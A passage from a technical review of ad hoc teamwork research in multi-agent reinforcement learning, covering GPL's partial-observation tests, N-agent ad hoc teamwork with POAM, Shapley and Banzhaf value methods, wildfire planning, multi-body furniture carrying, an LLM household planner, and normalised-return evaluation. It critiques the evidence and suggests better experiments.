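
They measured this separately by whether the shooter was a defender or an attacker and whether the target was in shooting range. The value for a defender with an attacker in range, which correlates with the learner's return at 0.85, began to rise around the twentieth checkpoint, or 3.2 million steps. The value for an attacker with a defender in range fell later in training, which is consistent with the learner having learned to stay out of the attackers' range.

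General improvement during training could explain the whole correlation. If each quantity is the sum of the same upward trend and independent random noise, and the trend accounts for 85 percent of the variation in each, their correlation is 0.85 even though neither affects the other. Rahman and colleagues also examined several measures related to shooting and reported the one with the highest correlation, which tends to overstate the relationship.

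The measurement does support the more modest conclusion that GPL's pair terms came to reflect the fact that a defender with an attacker in range is good for the learner. To show that this caused the higher returns, an analyst could start by removing the shared trend, either by correlating the change in the pair term between checkpoints with the next change in return, or by checking whether those of the eight runs in which the pair term rose early also improved early. Neither test would be conclusive, but either could contradict the explanation, which the original correlation could hardly have done.

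A similar analysis in Wolfpack provides weaker evidence. Individual terms gave a teammate's actions more value when the teammate was closer to the prey the learner was hunting. Pair terms increasingly favoured the combinations of actions that led to a capture. But Rahman and colleagues measured the pair terms only in the moments before successful captures. The model could have favoured the same combinations just before failed attempts, so the analysis should include those too.

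### The tests with a limited view

In 2023, Rahman and colleagues tested learners that see only part of the game. They used the limited-sight versions of foraging and Wolfpack described earlier, and replaced FortAttack with a task called Penalized Cooperative Navigation.

In the navigation task, agents move about a 12 × 12 grid with two destination cells, which are often far apart. The learner gets 1 point when it and a teammate cover both destinations, and the environment then picks a new pair. It loses 0.2 points if it reaches one destination while nobody covers the other. Since it sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself, it usually can't see the other destination. If a teammate will be there with probability p, stepping in has a positive expected reward for that step when

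p − 0.2(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 1/6. The learner has to estimate this probability from what it saw earlier.

The experiment compared GPL's three extensions for hidden information with three other learners. AE-GPL uses an autoencoder, VAE-GPL a variational autoencoder, and PF-GPL a particle filter with one, five or ten particles. GPL-Q treats each observation as the full state. DVRL is a single-agent method that keeps ten particles but has no model of teammates. PPO is a common reinforcement learning method, used here with a simple network that has no memory.

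The test again raised the cap on team size and used familiar types:

| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GPL | 0.99 ± 0.18 | 27.36 ± 2.9 | 0.64 ± 0.17 |
| AE-GPL | 0.88 ± 0.23 | 25.62 ± 1.06 | 0.96 ± 0.11 |
| GPL-Q | 1.03 ± 0.15 | 23.18 ± 1.3 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| PF-GPL, 10 particles | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 19.67 ± 2.0 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| PF-GPL, 5 particles | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 19.06 ± 1.5 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |
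| PF-GPL, 1 particle | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 14.73 ± 1.2 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| DVRL | 1.12 ± 0.61 | 20.26 ± 1.1 | 0.59 ± 0.12 |
| PPO | 0.95 ± 0.36 | 20.06 ± 1.2 | 0.42 ± 0.20 |

The methods' scores differ little in foraging. PPO keeps no memory of teammates that have moved out of sight, yet it scores about the same as the two autoencoder methods. Either memory matters little in this version of the game, or the other methods don't use it well. The scores differ most in navigation, where AE-GPL scores almost ten times as high as GPL-Q. This is expected because the most important information in that task is usually out of view.

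Both papers use a 10 × 10 grid for Wolfpack, so their results give a rough estimate of how much a limited view lowers the score. GPL-Q scored 36.36 with a full view and 23.18 with a limited one, a drop of about 13 points. VAE-GPL scored 27.36 with a limited view, recovering about a third of that drop. The estimate assumes that nothing else important changed between the two experiments.

Rahman and colleagues found no overall winner in these scores, so they also tested the learners with three and with five teammates and combined the results. They used the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, the scores 2, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 30 have an ordinary mean of 13 and an interquartile mean of 12. VAE-GPL and AE-GPL scored highest by this measure. The comparison used the last checkpoint of training instead of the best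 one, so its numbers aren't directly comparable to those above.

### Teammates from outside the training pool

The 2023 paper also includes what the 2021 test lacked, teammates of unseen types. Rahman and colleagues trained eight new agents with PPO, using a different random seed for each, and added them to the existing pool. The new agents see the full state. These are the returns with the enlarged pool:

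| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GPL | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 23.32 ± 3.48 | 0.17 ± 0.15 |
| AE-GPL | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 23.78 ± 1.69 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
| GPL-Q | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 21.28 ± 1.58 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| PF-GPL, 10 particles | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 18.12 ± 2.38 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| PF-GPL, 5 particles | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 15.85 ± 0.68 | 0.004 ± 0.02 |
| PF-GPL, 1 particle | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 12.88 ± 1.36 | 0.002 ± 0.03 |
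| DVRL | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 19.29 ± 0.96 | −0.11 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 18.43 ± 0.89 | −0.24 ± 0.12 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that DVRL and PPO fail to generalise to new partners, while VAE-GPL and AE-GPL still earn high returns in all three games. The scores support this only in part. In navigation, VAE-GPL and AE-GPL lose about three quarters of their earlier returns. They remain the best methods there, but 0.24 is not a high return in a game where AE-GPL previously averaged 0.96. In Wolfpack, DVRL and PPO lose only 5 and 8 percent, about the same as AE-GPL and GPL-Q, while VAE-GPL loses 15 percent.

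The losses in Wolfpack may be small because the new hunters require much the same play from the learner as the old ones. All eight new hunters come from one training method and differ only in their random seeds, so they may be near-duplicates of each other or of existing types. A cross-play matrix that included them would show whether the learner needed to learn anything new.

The losses are also diluted because the enlarged pool still contains the old types. If the environment draws evenly from nine old and eight new types in the grid games, only 47 percent of newcomers are of unseen types, and two teammates are both familiar 28 percent of the time. Evaluators should use a pool of only unseen types, or report the return separately for each number of unseen teammates.

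Unfamiliar partners alone seem unlikely to explain why DVRL and PPO collapse in foraging, where DVRL falls from 1.12 to 0.07. A foraging learner can lift many objects alone, and about half the newcomers should be familiar. The new teammates see the whole grid and may reach objects first, but AE-GPL still earns 0.76 beside them. A log of how many objects the learner attempted, and who took the others, would help to find the cause.

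### Knowing who is there and earning more

The particle filter was best at tracking which teammates were present but got lower returns than the two autoencoder methods. Rahman and colleagues also measured how well each method could reconstruct the state of the game and the teammates' actions. Accuracy in predicting teammates' actions was the best guide to a method's return in training. Predicting the state also helped, especially in navigation.

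This makes sense in the navigation task. When the learner is about to step onto one destination, the reward depends on whether a teammate is about to reach the other. The learner can't determine that just from the fact that two teammates are on the grid.

Two features of the analysis limit how far the result generalises. For each game, Rahman and colleagues measured the reconstruction errors on a single recorded episode, played by whichever method had earned the highest return in training. One episode contains only a few arrivals and departures, and a weaker method might never encounter the same situations. PF-GPL also differs from the autoencoder methods in many ways besides its estimate of who is present.

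The scores give only mixed support to the idea that PF-GPL needs more particles. With familiar teammates in Wolfpack, going from one particle to five adds 4.3 points, but going from five to ten adds only 0.6. With the enlarged pool, going from five to ten adds 2.3 points, though the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be zero.

A direct experiment would give AE-GPL a list of the teammates present at every step, in both training and testing, and leave everything else hidden. If its return hardly changed, knowing who is present would matter little in that game. A second version could also reveal the teammates' positions. Comparing the two gains would show whether the limited view is hard because the team is open or because the agent can't see far enough.

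## Other tests in which the team varies

Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack and FortAttack each put one learner among teammates that come and go. A designer who controls several robots at once, or whose robots have different bodies, may need another kind of test. The main alternatives differ in when the team changes:

| Setting | Does the team change during an episode? | Agents the designer controls |
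|---|---|---|
| N-agent ad hoc teamwork | No, each episode starts with a new team | One or more |
| Wildfire planning | Yes, units leave to refill and may return | One, which plans for itself |
| Carrying furniture | Not in the main tests, but in a demonstration | All |
| Tidying a house | Once, when the learner arrives | One |

### Several controlled agents among strangers

A company might send three of its robots to a warehouse where another company's robots already work. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, formalise this situation. A team has M agents, of which the designer controls N. At the start of each episode, a sampling procedure chooses N, then draws that many controlled agents and fills the other places with uncontrolled ones. The designer looks for the policy parameters θ with the highest expected return across these teams:

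maximise over θ: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If N is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork. If N equals M, it is joint training.

The sampling procedure can depend on the starting situation. For example, robots suited to heavy loads might be more likely to turn up near a loading dock. In the experiments, the number of controlled agents, N, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M − 1. The task fixes the team size, M, so each additional controlled agent replaces a stranger. Although the teams are closed, Wang and colleagues call the varying number of strangers "openness".

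Training one good ad hoc agent and copying it isn't enough in this setting, as a small game shows. Each of three agents picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one agent picks 1. Uncontrolled agents pick 1 with probability 1/3. With one controlled agent, the team wins 4/9 of the time whatever that agent does, so training gives it no reason to prefer any choice. If two copies of it then play with one uncontrolled agent, and each copy picks 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability

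(1 − p)(1/3 + p)

This is at most 4/9, reached at p = 1/3. Two agents can do better by dividing the roles. If one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever the uncontrolled agent picks 0, which happens 2/3 of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested this over 25 rounds, with 3 points for each win:

| | One controlled agent | Two controlled agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as a single agent, then copied | 33.4 ± 0.5 | 22.5 ± 8.3 |
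| Trained with varying numbers of controlled agents | 33.5 ± 0.5 | 48.9 ± 1.1 |
| Best possible | 33.3 | 50 |

The copies do worse than the 33.3 they could get with p = 1/3 because their training did not favour that value. If training were equally likely to produce any p between 0 and 1, the copies would average 25, close to the measured return.

### How POAM works

The method in the second row is POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling). Each controlled agent has a recurrent encoder, a network with memory that turns the agent's own observations and actions into one vector describing the rest of the team. During training, two decoders use this vector to predict what the other agents currently see and do. The loss is

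(squared error of the predicted observations) − log(probability given to the actions taken)

The policy takes the agent's current observation and the team vector as inputs. All controlled agents share the same networks, but each also receives its own number as an input, so the agents can learn different roles.

POAM trains its policy with PPO, which also needs a value network to estimate the expected return. The value network learns from the experience of every agent in the team, but the policy learns only from the controlled agents' experience because PPO is sensitive to data produced by another policy. Learning values from the strangers' play considerably improved POAM's results. Similarly, GPL learns about shooting from its teammates in FortAttack. POAM's training therefore requires access to what the strangers observe, which a simulator can provide but another company's robots may not.

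POAM would need changes before it could play in an open team. GPL keeps a separate memory for each teammate, but POAM mixes everyone into a single vector, which has no part to delete when a teammate leaves. POAM's observations also have a fixed length for each task.

### The StarCraft and predator-prey tests

The simplest of the five tasks is a two-dimensional chase built in the multi-agent particle environment. Three predators pursue a prey that has already learned to escape, and the team gets 1 point for every step in which at least two of them touch it. As in Wolfpack, a predator needs a partner to score, but here the reward doesn't grow with the size of the pack.

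The other four tasks are battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In three, marines fight a slightly larger enemy force (5v6, 8v9 and 10v11). In the fourth, 3s5z, three stalkers face five zealots. The team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning, and the total is scaled so that the nominal maximum is 20. A team may shrink during a battle as units die, but no new units join.

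For uncontrolled teammates, Wang and colleagues trained whole teams with five joint training methods: VDN, QMIX, IQL, IPPO and MAPPO. They kept only tasks in which agents from different training runs worked noticeably worse together than agents from the same run. Even so, the cost of mixing teams varies a lot between tasks. MAPPO's returns show this:

| Task | MAPPO with its own team | MAPPO mixed with the other methods' teams | Copies of a singly trained POAM agent, in mixed teams |
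|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 10.6 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 5v6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| 8v9 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 10v11 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| 3s5z | 16.9 | 11.6 | 19.1 |

MAPPO loses 9 points with unfamiliar partners in 5v6 but fewer than 3 in 10v11. An adaptable agent therefore has the least to gain in 10v11, the largest battle, so 5v6 and the chase are better tests of adaptation. In 3s5z, copies of a singly trained agent already score close to 20, so that task is a poor test of whether controlled agents need to train together. The case for training them together is clearer in 10v11, where a team of only such copies scores 12.2, below their average in mixed teams.

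POAM was mainly compared with IPPO-NAHT, which trains in the same mixed teams but has no model of its teammates. POAM reached higher final returns in the chase, 5v6 and 3s5z. In 8v9 and 10v11, the two methods had about the same final returns. This fits the table, at least for the two largest battles, where mixing teams hurts performance less.

### Unseen teammates in the NAHT tests

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of unseen teammate. The first kind came from rerunning the same five training methods with new random seeds. POAM and IPPO-NAHT both did worse with these teammates than with their training partners. POAM kept a significant lead over IPPO-NAHT in the chase, 5v6 and 3s5z, and a smaller one in the other two tasks. The second kind came from training methods the controlled agents had not encountered. The agents trained with teammates from MAPPO, QMIX and IQL, then played with teammates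 from IPPO and VDN. POAM again generally did better.

The second test is closer to meeting a new kind of partner, though all five methods still train a team jointly for the same reward. Neither test includes human partners or partners that follow hand-written rules.

The scoring rule also makes it harder to see how well a method works with unfamiliar teammates. The M–N score averages the returns for every N from 1 to M − 1, with 128 episodes for each. In 10v11, only one of the nine values of N tests a single controlled agent with nine unfamiliar teammates, while N = 9 tests nine controlled agents with one unfamiliar teammate. A method could therefore raise its average by improving cooperation among its own agents. Results should include a separate return for each N, especially N = 1, which is closest to ordinary ad hoc teamwork.

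POAM's predictions give better evidence of adaptation. Late in training, its estimates of what the other agents see and do become more accurate over an episode as it observes them. This shows that the vector picks up information about the current team. To test whether that information is useful, an evaluator could freeze the vector after the first few steps and measure how much the return falls.

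### Shapley and Banzhaf Machines

*Shapley Machine*, from June 2025, and the November 2026 framework by Jianhong Wang and colleagues apply cooperative game theory to the same problem. Both start from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a team achieves among its members. Jianhong Wang is the first author of both and also led the work on CIAO, while Caroline Wang led the work on POAM.

The 2026 framework splits the value of a team into internal cooperation and external teamwork. To see how, suppose agents 1 and 2 are controlled and agent 3 is a stranger. Each could earn 1 point alone. Agents 1 and 2 could earn 4 together, 1 and 3 could earn 3, 2 and 3 could earn 2, and all three could earn 8. The split gives each group only the value that its smaller subgroups don't already account for:

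| Group | Added value | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Internal |
| 2 | 1 | Internal |
| 1 and 2 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | Internal |
| 3 | 1 | External |
| 1 and 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | External |
| 2 and 3 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | External |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 2 | External |

Each part totals 4 points. Joint training involves no strangers, so it addresses only the internal part. The external part includes the point that agent 3 earns alone, so it measures more than cooperation with strangers.

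The Shapley value divides each group's added value equally among its members. Agent 1 gets 1 + 2/2 + 1/2 + 2/3, or about 3.17, agent 2 gets about 2.67, and agent 3 gets about 2.17. Calculating these shares directly would require the value of every possible group. The Shapley Machine instead trains a value estimate for each agent and pushes the estimates to satisfy three axioms that together define the Shapley value:

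- **Efficiency.** The agents' values add up to the team's value. The method adjusts each agent's reward by subtracting the changes in value it attributes to the others, and penalises any gap between the sum and the team's return.
- **Symmetry.** Interchangeable agents get equal values. The structure of the shared networks takes care of this.
- **Linearity.** If a game is a weighted sum of simpler games, an agent's value is the same weighted sum of its values in those games. Wang and colleagues use this to justify a standard learning target that blends returns estimated over one step, two steps and so on, up to a limit m.

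The Banzhaf Machine drops Efficiency and gives every agent the unadjusted team reward. It therefore differs from POAM only in the limit m.

### How much the axioms explain

The theory sets m to the number of possible groups, 2ᴹ − 1, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five. Wang and colleagues assign longer returns to larger groups because estimates for both tend to vary more, but the axioms don't require this assignment.

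They also give the number of groups as 127 for 8v9 and 511 for 10v11, but the formula gives 255 for eight agents and 1,023 for ten. In practice the error hardly matters. They cap m at the episode length (120 steps in 8v9), and the weights shrink by 5 percent with each extra step, so returns longer than 120 steps would have only about 0.2 percent of the total weight.

The Efficiency adjustment is also much smaller than the theory prescribes. The method multiplies it by 0.01 because early value estimates are unreliable. Even at that size, the adjustment made training unstable in the two largest battles, probably because it adds up the errors in every other agent's estimate. Limiting how much the value estimates could change at each update helped POAM.

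In *Shapley Machine*, the method did better than POAM in the chase, 3s5z and 5v6, and matched it in 8v9 and 10v11. The 2026 tests with unseen teammates separate the effects of the axioms. When the teammates came from new seeds of familiar training methods, the Shapley version of POAM did better than both the Banzhaf version and plain POAM in every task except 10v11. When they came from unseen training methods, the Banzhaf version did at least as well as the Shapley version in most cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Efficiency axiom may weaken generalisation to unseen types of teammate.

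That reading is plausible for the three smaller tasks. But in 8v9 and 10v11, m equals the episode length, so the Banzhaf version is the same algorithm as POAM. If it does as well as the Shapley version there, the new framework has added nothing to POAM. The intervals are also wide, partly because the scores average over different numbers of controlled agents. The Banzhaf version is a sensible first choice for new kinds of partner, since it is simpler and the evidence for the extra axiom is weakest for such partners.

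### Fighting wildfires when partners may be absent

In the wildfire problem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2016), firefighting units leave to refill and may return. It is suitable for testing agents that may not know which teammates are still working. Each unit plans for itself, using a model of how fires spread and how other units behave. In simulation, planners that accounted for departures did better than earlier ones that ignored them.

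A small example shows what such a planner does. A unit is spraying a large fire and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its partner is spraying too. The fire shrinks in a given step with probability 0.8 if both are spraying and 0.3 if the unit is alone. If the fire doesn't shrink, the two possibilities have weights of

partner present: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
partner absent: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

so the chance that the partner is there falls to 40 percent. Suppose staying is worth 10 points with a partner and nothing without one, while a smaller fire nearby is worth 5. Staying is now worth only 4 points on average, so the unit should move.

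If the unit could find out by radio whether its partner was there, it would stay in 40 percent of cases and move in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 points for the message. Kakarlapudi and colleagues (2022) extended wildfire planning to units that weigh the benefit of a message against what they give up for it. The 2019 method of Eck and colleagues uses a tree search to plan in large teams and models only a few peers.

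Departures in this problem depend on what the units do, as in FortAttack, but a unit can partly predict them by tracking how much its partner has sprayed. If two units can each spray for five steps and then need five to refill, starting together leaves the fire unattended half the time, while taking turns always keeps one unit there. Taking turns is better if an unattended fire grows back, but worse if the fire needs two units at once.

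Planning tests mainly measure how well an agent deals with uncertainty about who is present. They are less useful for testing cooperation with unseen types, because the planner starts with models of the types it may meet. A learner such as GPL has to work out those models from experience, so anyone comparing the two should state what information each was given. More recent wildfire work, such as *TANDEM* by Saleh Abadi and colleagues, trains all the firefighters, so they can still leave but don't have to work with strangers.

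### Carrying furniture with different bodies

*One Policy, Many Bodies* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated humanoids that walk to a table, lift it together, carry it to a target and put it down. The bodies differ in height, strength and joints, and some are robots. One policy controls every body, but each agent acts on its own observations and a description of its own body and its partners' bodies.

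The policy trained with 320 bodies in teams of two to four. In the first stage of training, every team consisted of identical bodies. In the second, 70 percent of the copies of the simulation had mixed teams instead. The number of agents could change between episodes, but each copy kept the same assigned bodies throughout a stage. These are the percentages of test episodes in which the team put the table down at the target without anyone falling:

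| Agents in the team | Familiar bodies | Unseen bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| 12 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| 16 | 51.0 | 48.6 |

The policy works in teams three times as large as any in training, but a team can succeed without every agent helping throughout. In teams of eight familiar bodies, all the agents were holding the table for only 59 percent of the carry. A test of teamwork should report this percentage along with success, since a few strong agents may be able to carry the table without the rest.

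The same policy controls familiar and unseen bodies, so an unseen body is not an unseen type. The closest parallel in the three standard games is a newcomer with a different level in foraging, since the learner can see that level just as it can see a partner's body here. When Cao and colleagues trained the policy without descriptions of its partners' bodies, average success with familiar bodies fell from 93.0 percent to 89.4 percent, and the table's average final distance from the target rose from 0.38 metres to 0.86 metres.

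Cao and colleagues also show that the policy can continue when a body joins or leaves partway through a carry. This is openness within an episode, which the policy wasn't trained for. The success rates above are for teams whose members don't change, so they don't measure how reliably the policy handles such changes.

A proper test would need many episodes with departures at different moments, because in a physical task a departure has an immediate effect. If four agents share the weight of a 40-kilogram table equally and one lets go, each of the others has to hold about 13 kilograms instead of 10. With only two agents, the one left has to hold all 40. In Wolfpack, by contrast, the remaining hunters can choose a new plan at the next step. The evaluator should record falls and drops just after each change separately from the final result, and compare departures during the lift with departures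 on level ground.

### Joining a household team late

In the standard games, the learner is there from the start and its teammates come and go. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the learner instead joins a team of robots that is already tidying a simulated house. The team is fixed after the learner arrives at step t₀, so each episode has at most one change, or none if t₀ = 0.

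The robots have to find misplaced objects and put them where they belong. Some can pick things up, and others can only move around and look. They also differ in height, battery life and how much weight they can lift.

The learner plans with a large language model. It generates and ranks several candidate tasks, such as exploring the bedroom or returning a laptop to a desk, then announces its first choice to the team. If a teammate replies that it has already explored the bedroom, the learner can reject that task and consider the next one.

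Liu and colleagues tested this planner with three kinds of existing team. These are the success rates, in percent, when the learner arrives at step 0:

| Added robot | Rule-based team | Trained team | Language-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Random | 15.3 | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Rule-based | 18.1 | 15.6 | 23.1 |
| Language model, simplest version | 18.3 | 15.7 | 23.3 |
| Language model that checks its plans with the team | 21.0 | 18.1 | 26.3 |

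The first two rows are controls of a kind that the three standard games lack. They show how much the team achieves without the learner, and that adding a robot that acts at random doesn't help. With the rule-based team, the full planner adds 5.7 points, but a simple rule-based robot would have added 2.8 of those. Consulting the team seems to account for part of the remaining gain, but the full planner also ranks several options before it asks.

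An added robot helps the rule-based team less when it joins late. When it joins at step 50, the rule-based newcomer raises success by 2.1 points instead of 2.8, and the simplest language-model version raises it by 1.9 instead of 3.0. A late newcomer has less time to work and has missed what the team found earlier. An evaluator could separate these causes by giving some late arrivals a full record of the first 50 steps and comparing them with late arrivals that get none.

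This test is easier than open ad hoc teamwork in one important respect, because the teammates tell the learner what they can do and what they are doing, so it has little need to infer a hidden type from their behaviour. Liu and colleagues built an interface that translates messages between the learner and the different kinds of team. Running the same episodes with teammates that never reply would show how well the learner can join a team by observation alone.

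## What a good score shows about new partners

The 2021 test by Rahman and colleagues covers larger teams and new combinations of familiar partner types, so a good score is weak evidence that a learner would do well with a partner that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

### Seven kinds of novelty

At least seven things can differ between training and testing. In this table, "tested" means tested in the 2021 test, and a "small change" means a new setting, schedule or teammate pool with the same game rules.

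| What is new | Level-Based Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Tested | Tested | Tested, but the cap on attackers rises too |
| Composition | Tested, but only in larger teams | Tested, but only in larger teams | Tested, but only in larger teams |
| Type | Small change: hold out some types | Small change: hold out some types | Small change: hold out a type of guard |
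| Behaviour that changes during a stay | Small change: switch types without notice | Small change: switch types without notice | Small change: switch types without notice |
| Rate of arrivals | Small change: shorten stays and waits | Small change: shorten stays and waits | Cannot test separately, because departures depend on play |
| Layout or task | Small change: resize the grid. Cannot test new rooms or jobs | Small change: resize the grid. Cannot test new rooms or jobs | Small change: widen the field. Cannot test new rooms or jobs |
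| Human partners | Small change: add a teammate trained on human games | Cannot test without new human players or data | Cannot test without new human players or data |

The 2023 tests by Rahman and colleagues and the 2024 tests of CIAO both made the change needed for unseen types.

The layout row is the weakest for all three games. A larger foraging grid makes the walks longer, but the learner still does the same job. But in a kitchen with a wall down the middle, one cook may have to fetch ingredients while the other cooks, so a new layout can require a new division of work.

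A partner can also have new goals, although *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of studies give all agents the same reward. A foraging test could include a teammate that gets extra points for one particular object. The learner would then have to decide when to help and when to collect something else.

### Unseen types in foraging

*JaxAHT* offers the most careful evidence on unseen teammate types in foraging. Its formal model fixes the number of agents, so its results are not evidence about open teams.

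The library's foraging teammates include twelve hand-written strategies, agents from several training methods and one agent derived from 1,299 games played by people.

*JaxAHT* uses these teammates, along with others for Overcooked and a small version of the card game Hanabi, to compare methods under controlled conditions. For each method and task, it tries 140 settings of the hyperparameters, which are values chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The exception is Fictitious Co-Play, which has only 90 possible settings, so it tries them all. It picks the best setting using a separate group of teammates that appear in neither training nor the final test. Methods of the same kind then get the same number of training steps, and each runs with five random seeds.

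No method did best on all five tasks. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first at least once. Caroline Wang led the work on ROTATE and is also the library's corresponding author, so it is reassuring that the comparison doesn't simply favour her method. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well for such a simple method. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons, in which newer methods beat it, may have controlled computing effort less strictly.

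The comparison also tested whether explicitly modelling teammates helps. LIAM and MeLIBA add networks that summarise the current teammate from the history of play, while PPO has none. In foraging, all three performed about the same on both grid sizes. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO, and LIAM did better than PPO in one of the two kitchens. In the small version of Hanabi, both modelling methods did markedly worse than PPO.

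The proposed explanation is that Overcooked has roles, so what a cook should do depends on its partner. If the partner only fetches onions, for example, the cook should plate and deliver the soup. In foraging, a learner can do reasonably well with almost any partner by heading for a sensible object. This fits the 2021 scores, in which GPL's lead was also least certain in foraging.

But the foraging result doesn't show that recognising teammates is useless there. The PPO learner has a memory too, so it may learn to recognise teammates without a separate network. The comparison also leaves out GPL, which uses its agent model differently.

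Some of the test teammates are also less new than they seem. They include agents from CoMeDi, one of the methods that generated training teammates, and the group used for choosing settings also contains CoMeDi agents. COLE, often the weakest method, did best with teammates from ordinary joint training, probably because it trains with similar ones. Evaluators should therefore report a separate score for each source of teammates.

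### Returns relative to a best response

Average return is hard to interpret when some teammates are much weaker than others. A return of 0.09 may be poor beside a strong forager and nearly perfect beside a weak one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore divide the learner's return by the best return that anyone could get with the same teammate:

normalised return = (learner's return with teammate) / (best response's return with teammate)

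A score of 1 means that the learner did as well as possible. *JaxAHT* also uses this measure. In its version of foraging, the highest possible return is 0.5. Suppose two learners play with a strong teammate and a weak one:

| | Strong teammate | Weak teammate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response's return | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Learner A's return | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Learner B's return | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.245 |
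| Learner A, normalised | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Learner B, normalised | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Learner A has a slightly higher average return because it does better where more points are available. After normalisation, learner B scores well ahead because, with the weak teammate, A gets only half of the return it could.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the best response. Suppose the evaluator trains a best response to the weak teammate, but training goes badly and the trained policy gets only 0.06 instead of 0.10. Learner A's score with that teammate then rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and its average rises from 0.70 to 0.87. Learner B's score rises to 1.5, which reveals the mistake because a score above 1 should be impossible. Learner A's scores alone would not have revealed it.

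*JaxAHT*'s trained best responses sometimes fell short in this way. The library's explanation is that a learner with varied training partners picks up skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner. Training time may also matter, since each best response trained for 10 million steps, while the learners in the final comparison trained for at least 30 million.

*JaxAHT* addressed the problem by raising each estimate to the highest return seen with that teammate. In the example, this would set the weak teammate's estimated best-response return to 0.09, giving learner A an average of 0.73 and B an average of 0.90. Both are still slightly too high. The correction also makes scores depend on which methods were tested, because a stronger learner tested later would lower everyone's earlier scores. Papers should publish the unscaled returns and the estimates used to scale them.

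The ratio doesn't work with negative returns, which are common in FortAttack. If the best response gets −2 and the learner −4, the ratio is 2, although the learner did worse. An evaluator can measure from the return of an idle learner instead:

(learner's return − idle return) / (best response's return − idle return)

If a team earns 10 points with an idle learner, 14 with the trained learner and 18 with the best response, the trained learner's score is (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5. The simple ratio, 14 / 18, would be 0.78, but the teammates earn 10 of those 14 points even when the learner is idle.

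Open teams also need a different reference. Training a best response to every possible team would take far too long and would ignore arrivals and departures. A practical substitute is one strong learner that trains under the test conditions and receives each newcomer's type on arrival. Like any trained reference, it may achieve less than the best possible return.

### When the situation is new rather than the partner

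A learner may understand a new partner well enough but still do badly because it faces a situation that never came up in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. This lights a bulb whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

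Bob can always answer correctly, whichever button Alice presses. Yet Bobs that trained with a single Alice did badly with other Alices because they had learned only the bulbs their own Alice lit. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents separately, each playing with a copy of itself, and paired them up afterwards. They also trained ten agents that began each episode in a situation taken from games between different members of the group. These agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they couldn't agree on conventions with anyone else. The average returns in the three kitchens where ordinary training left a large gap were:

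| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with own copy | Ordinary training: with new partners | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remains, so something else must also contribute there. The extra starting situations came from games between the same agents that later played together. So the experiment diagnoses the problem well, but it doesn't show that the same training would prepare an agent for completely unfamiliar partners.

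The argument also applies to the three standard games. A Wolfpack learner might fail with waiting hunters because it doesn't recognise them, or because they leave it in positions it has rarely seen. Open teams make it easier to tell these apart, because the evaluator can let the learner play with a waiting hunter for 50 steps and then replace that hunter with a familiar type in the same position. If the learner still does badly, the positions are probably the problem. The evaluator should also start a strong reference learner from the same positions, in case they are bad for any learner.

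Training in an open team probably helps with this problem, since every newcomer starts from a situation that others created. Some of the benefit of open training may therefore come from practice with more varied positions and have little to do with reading teammates.

### New partners and new layouts in OvercookedV2

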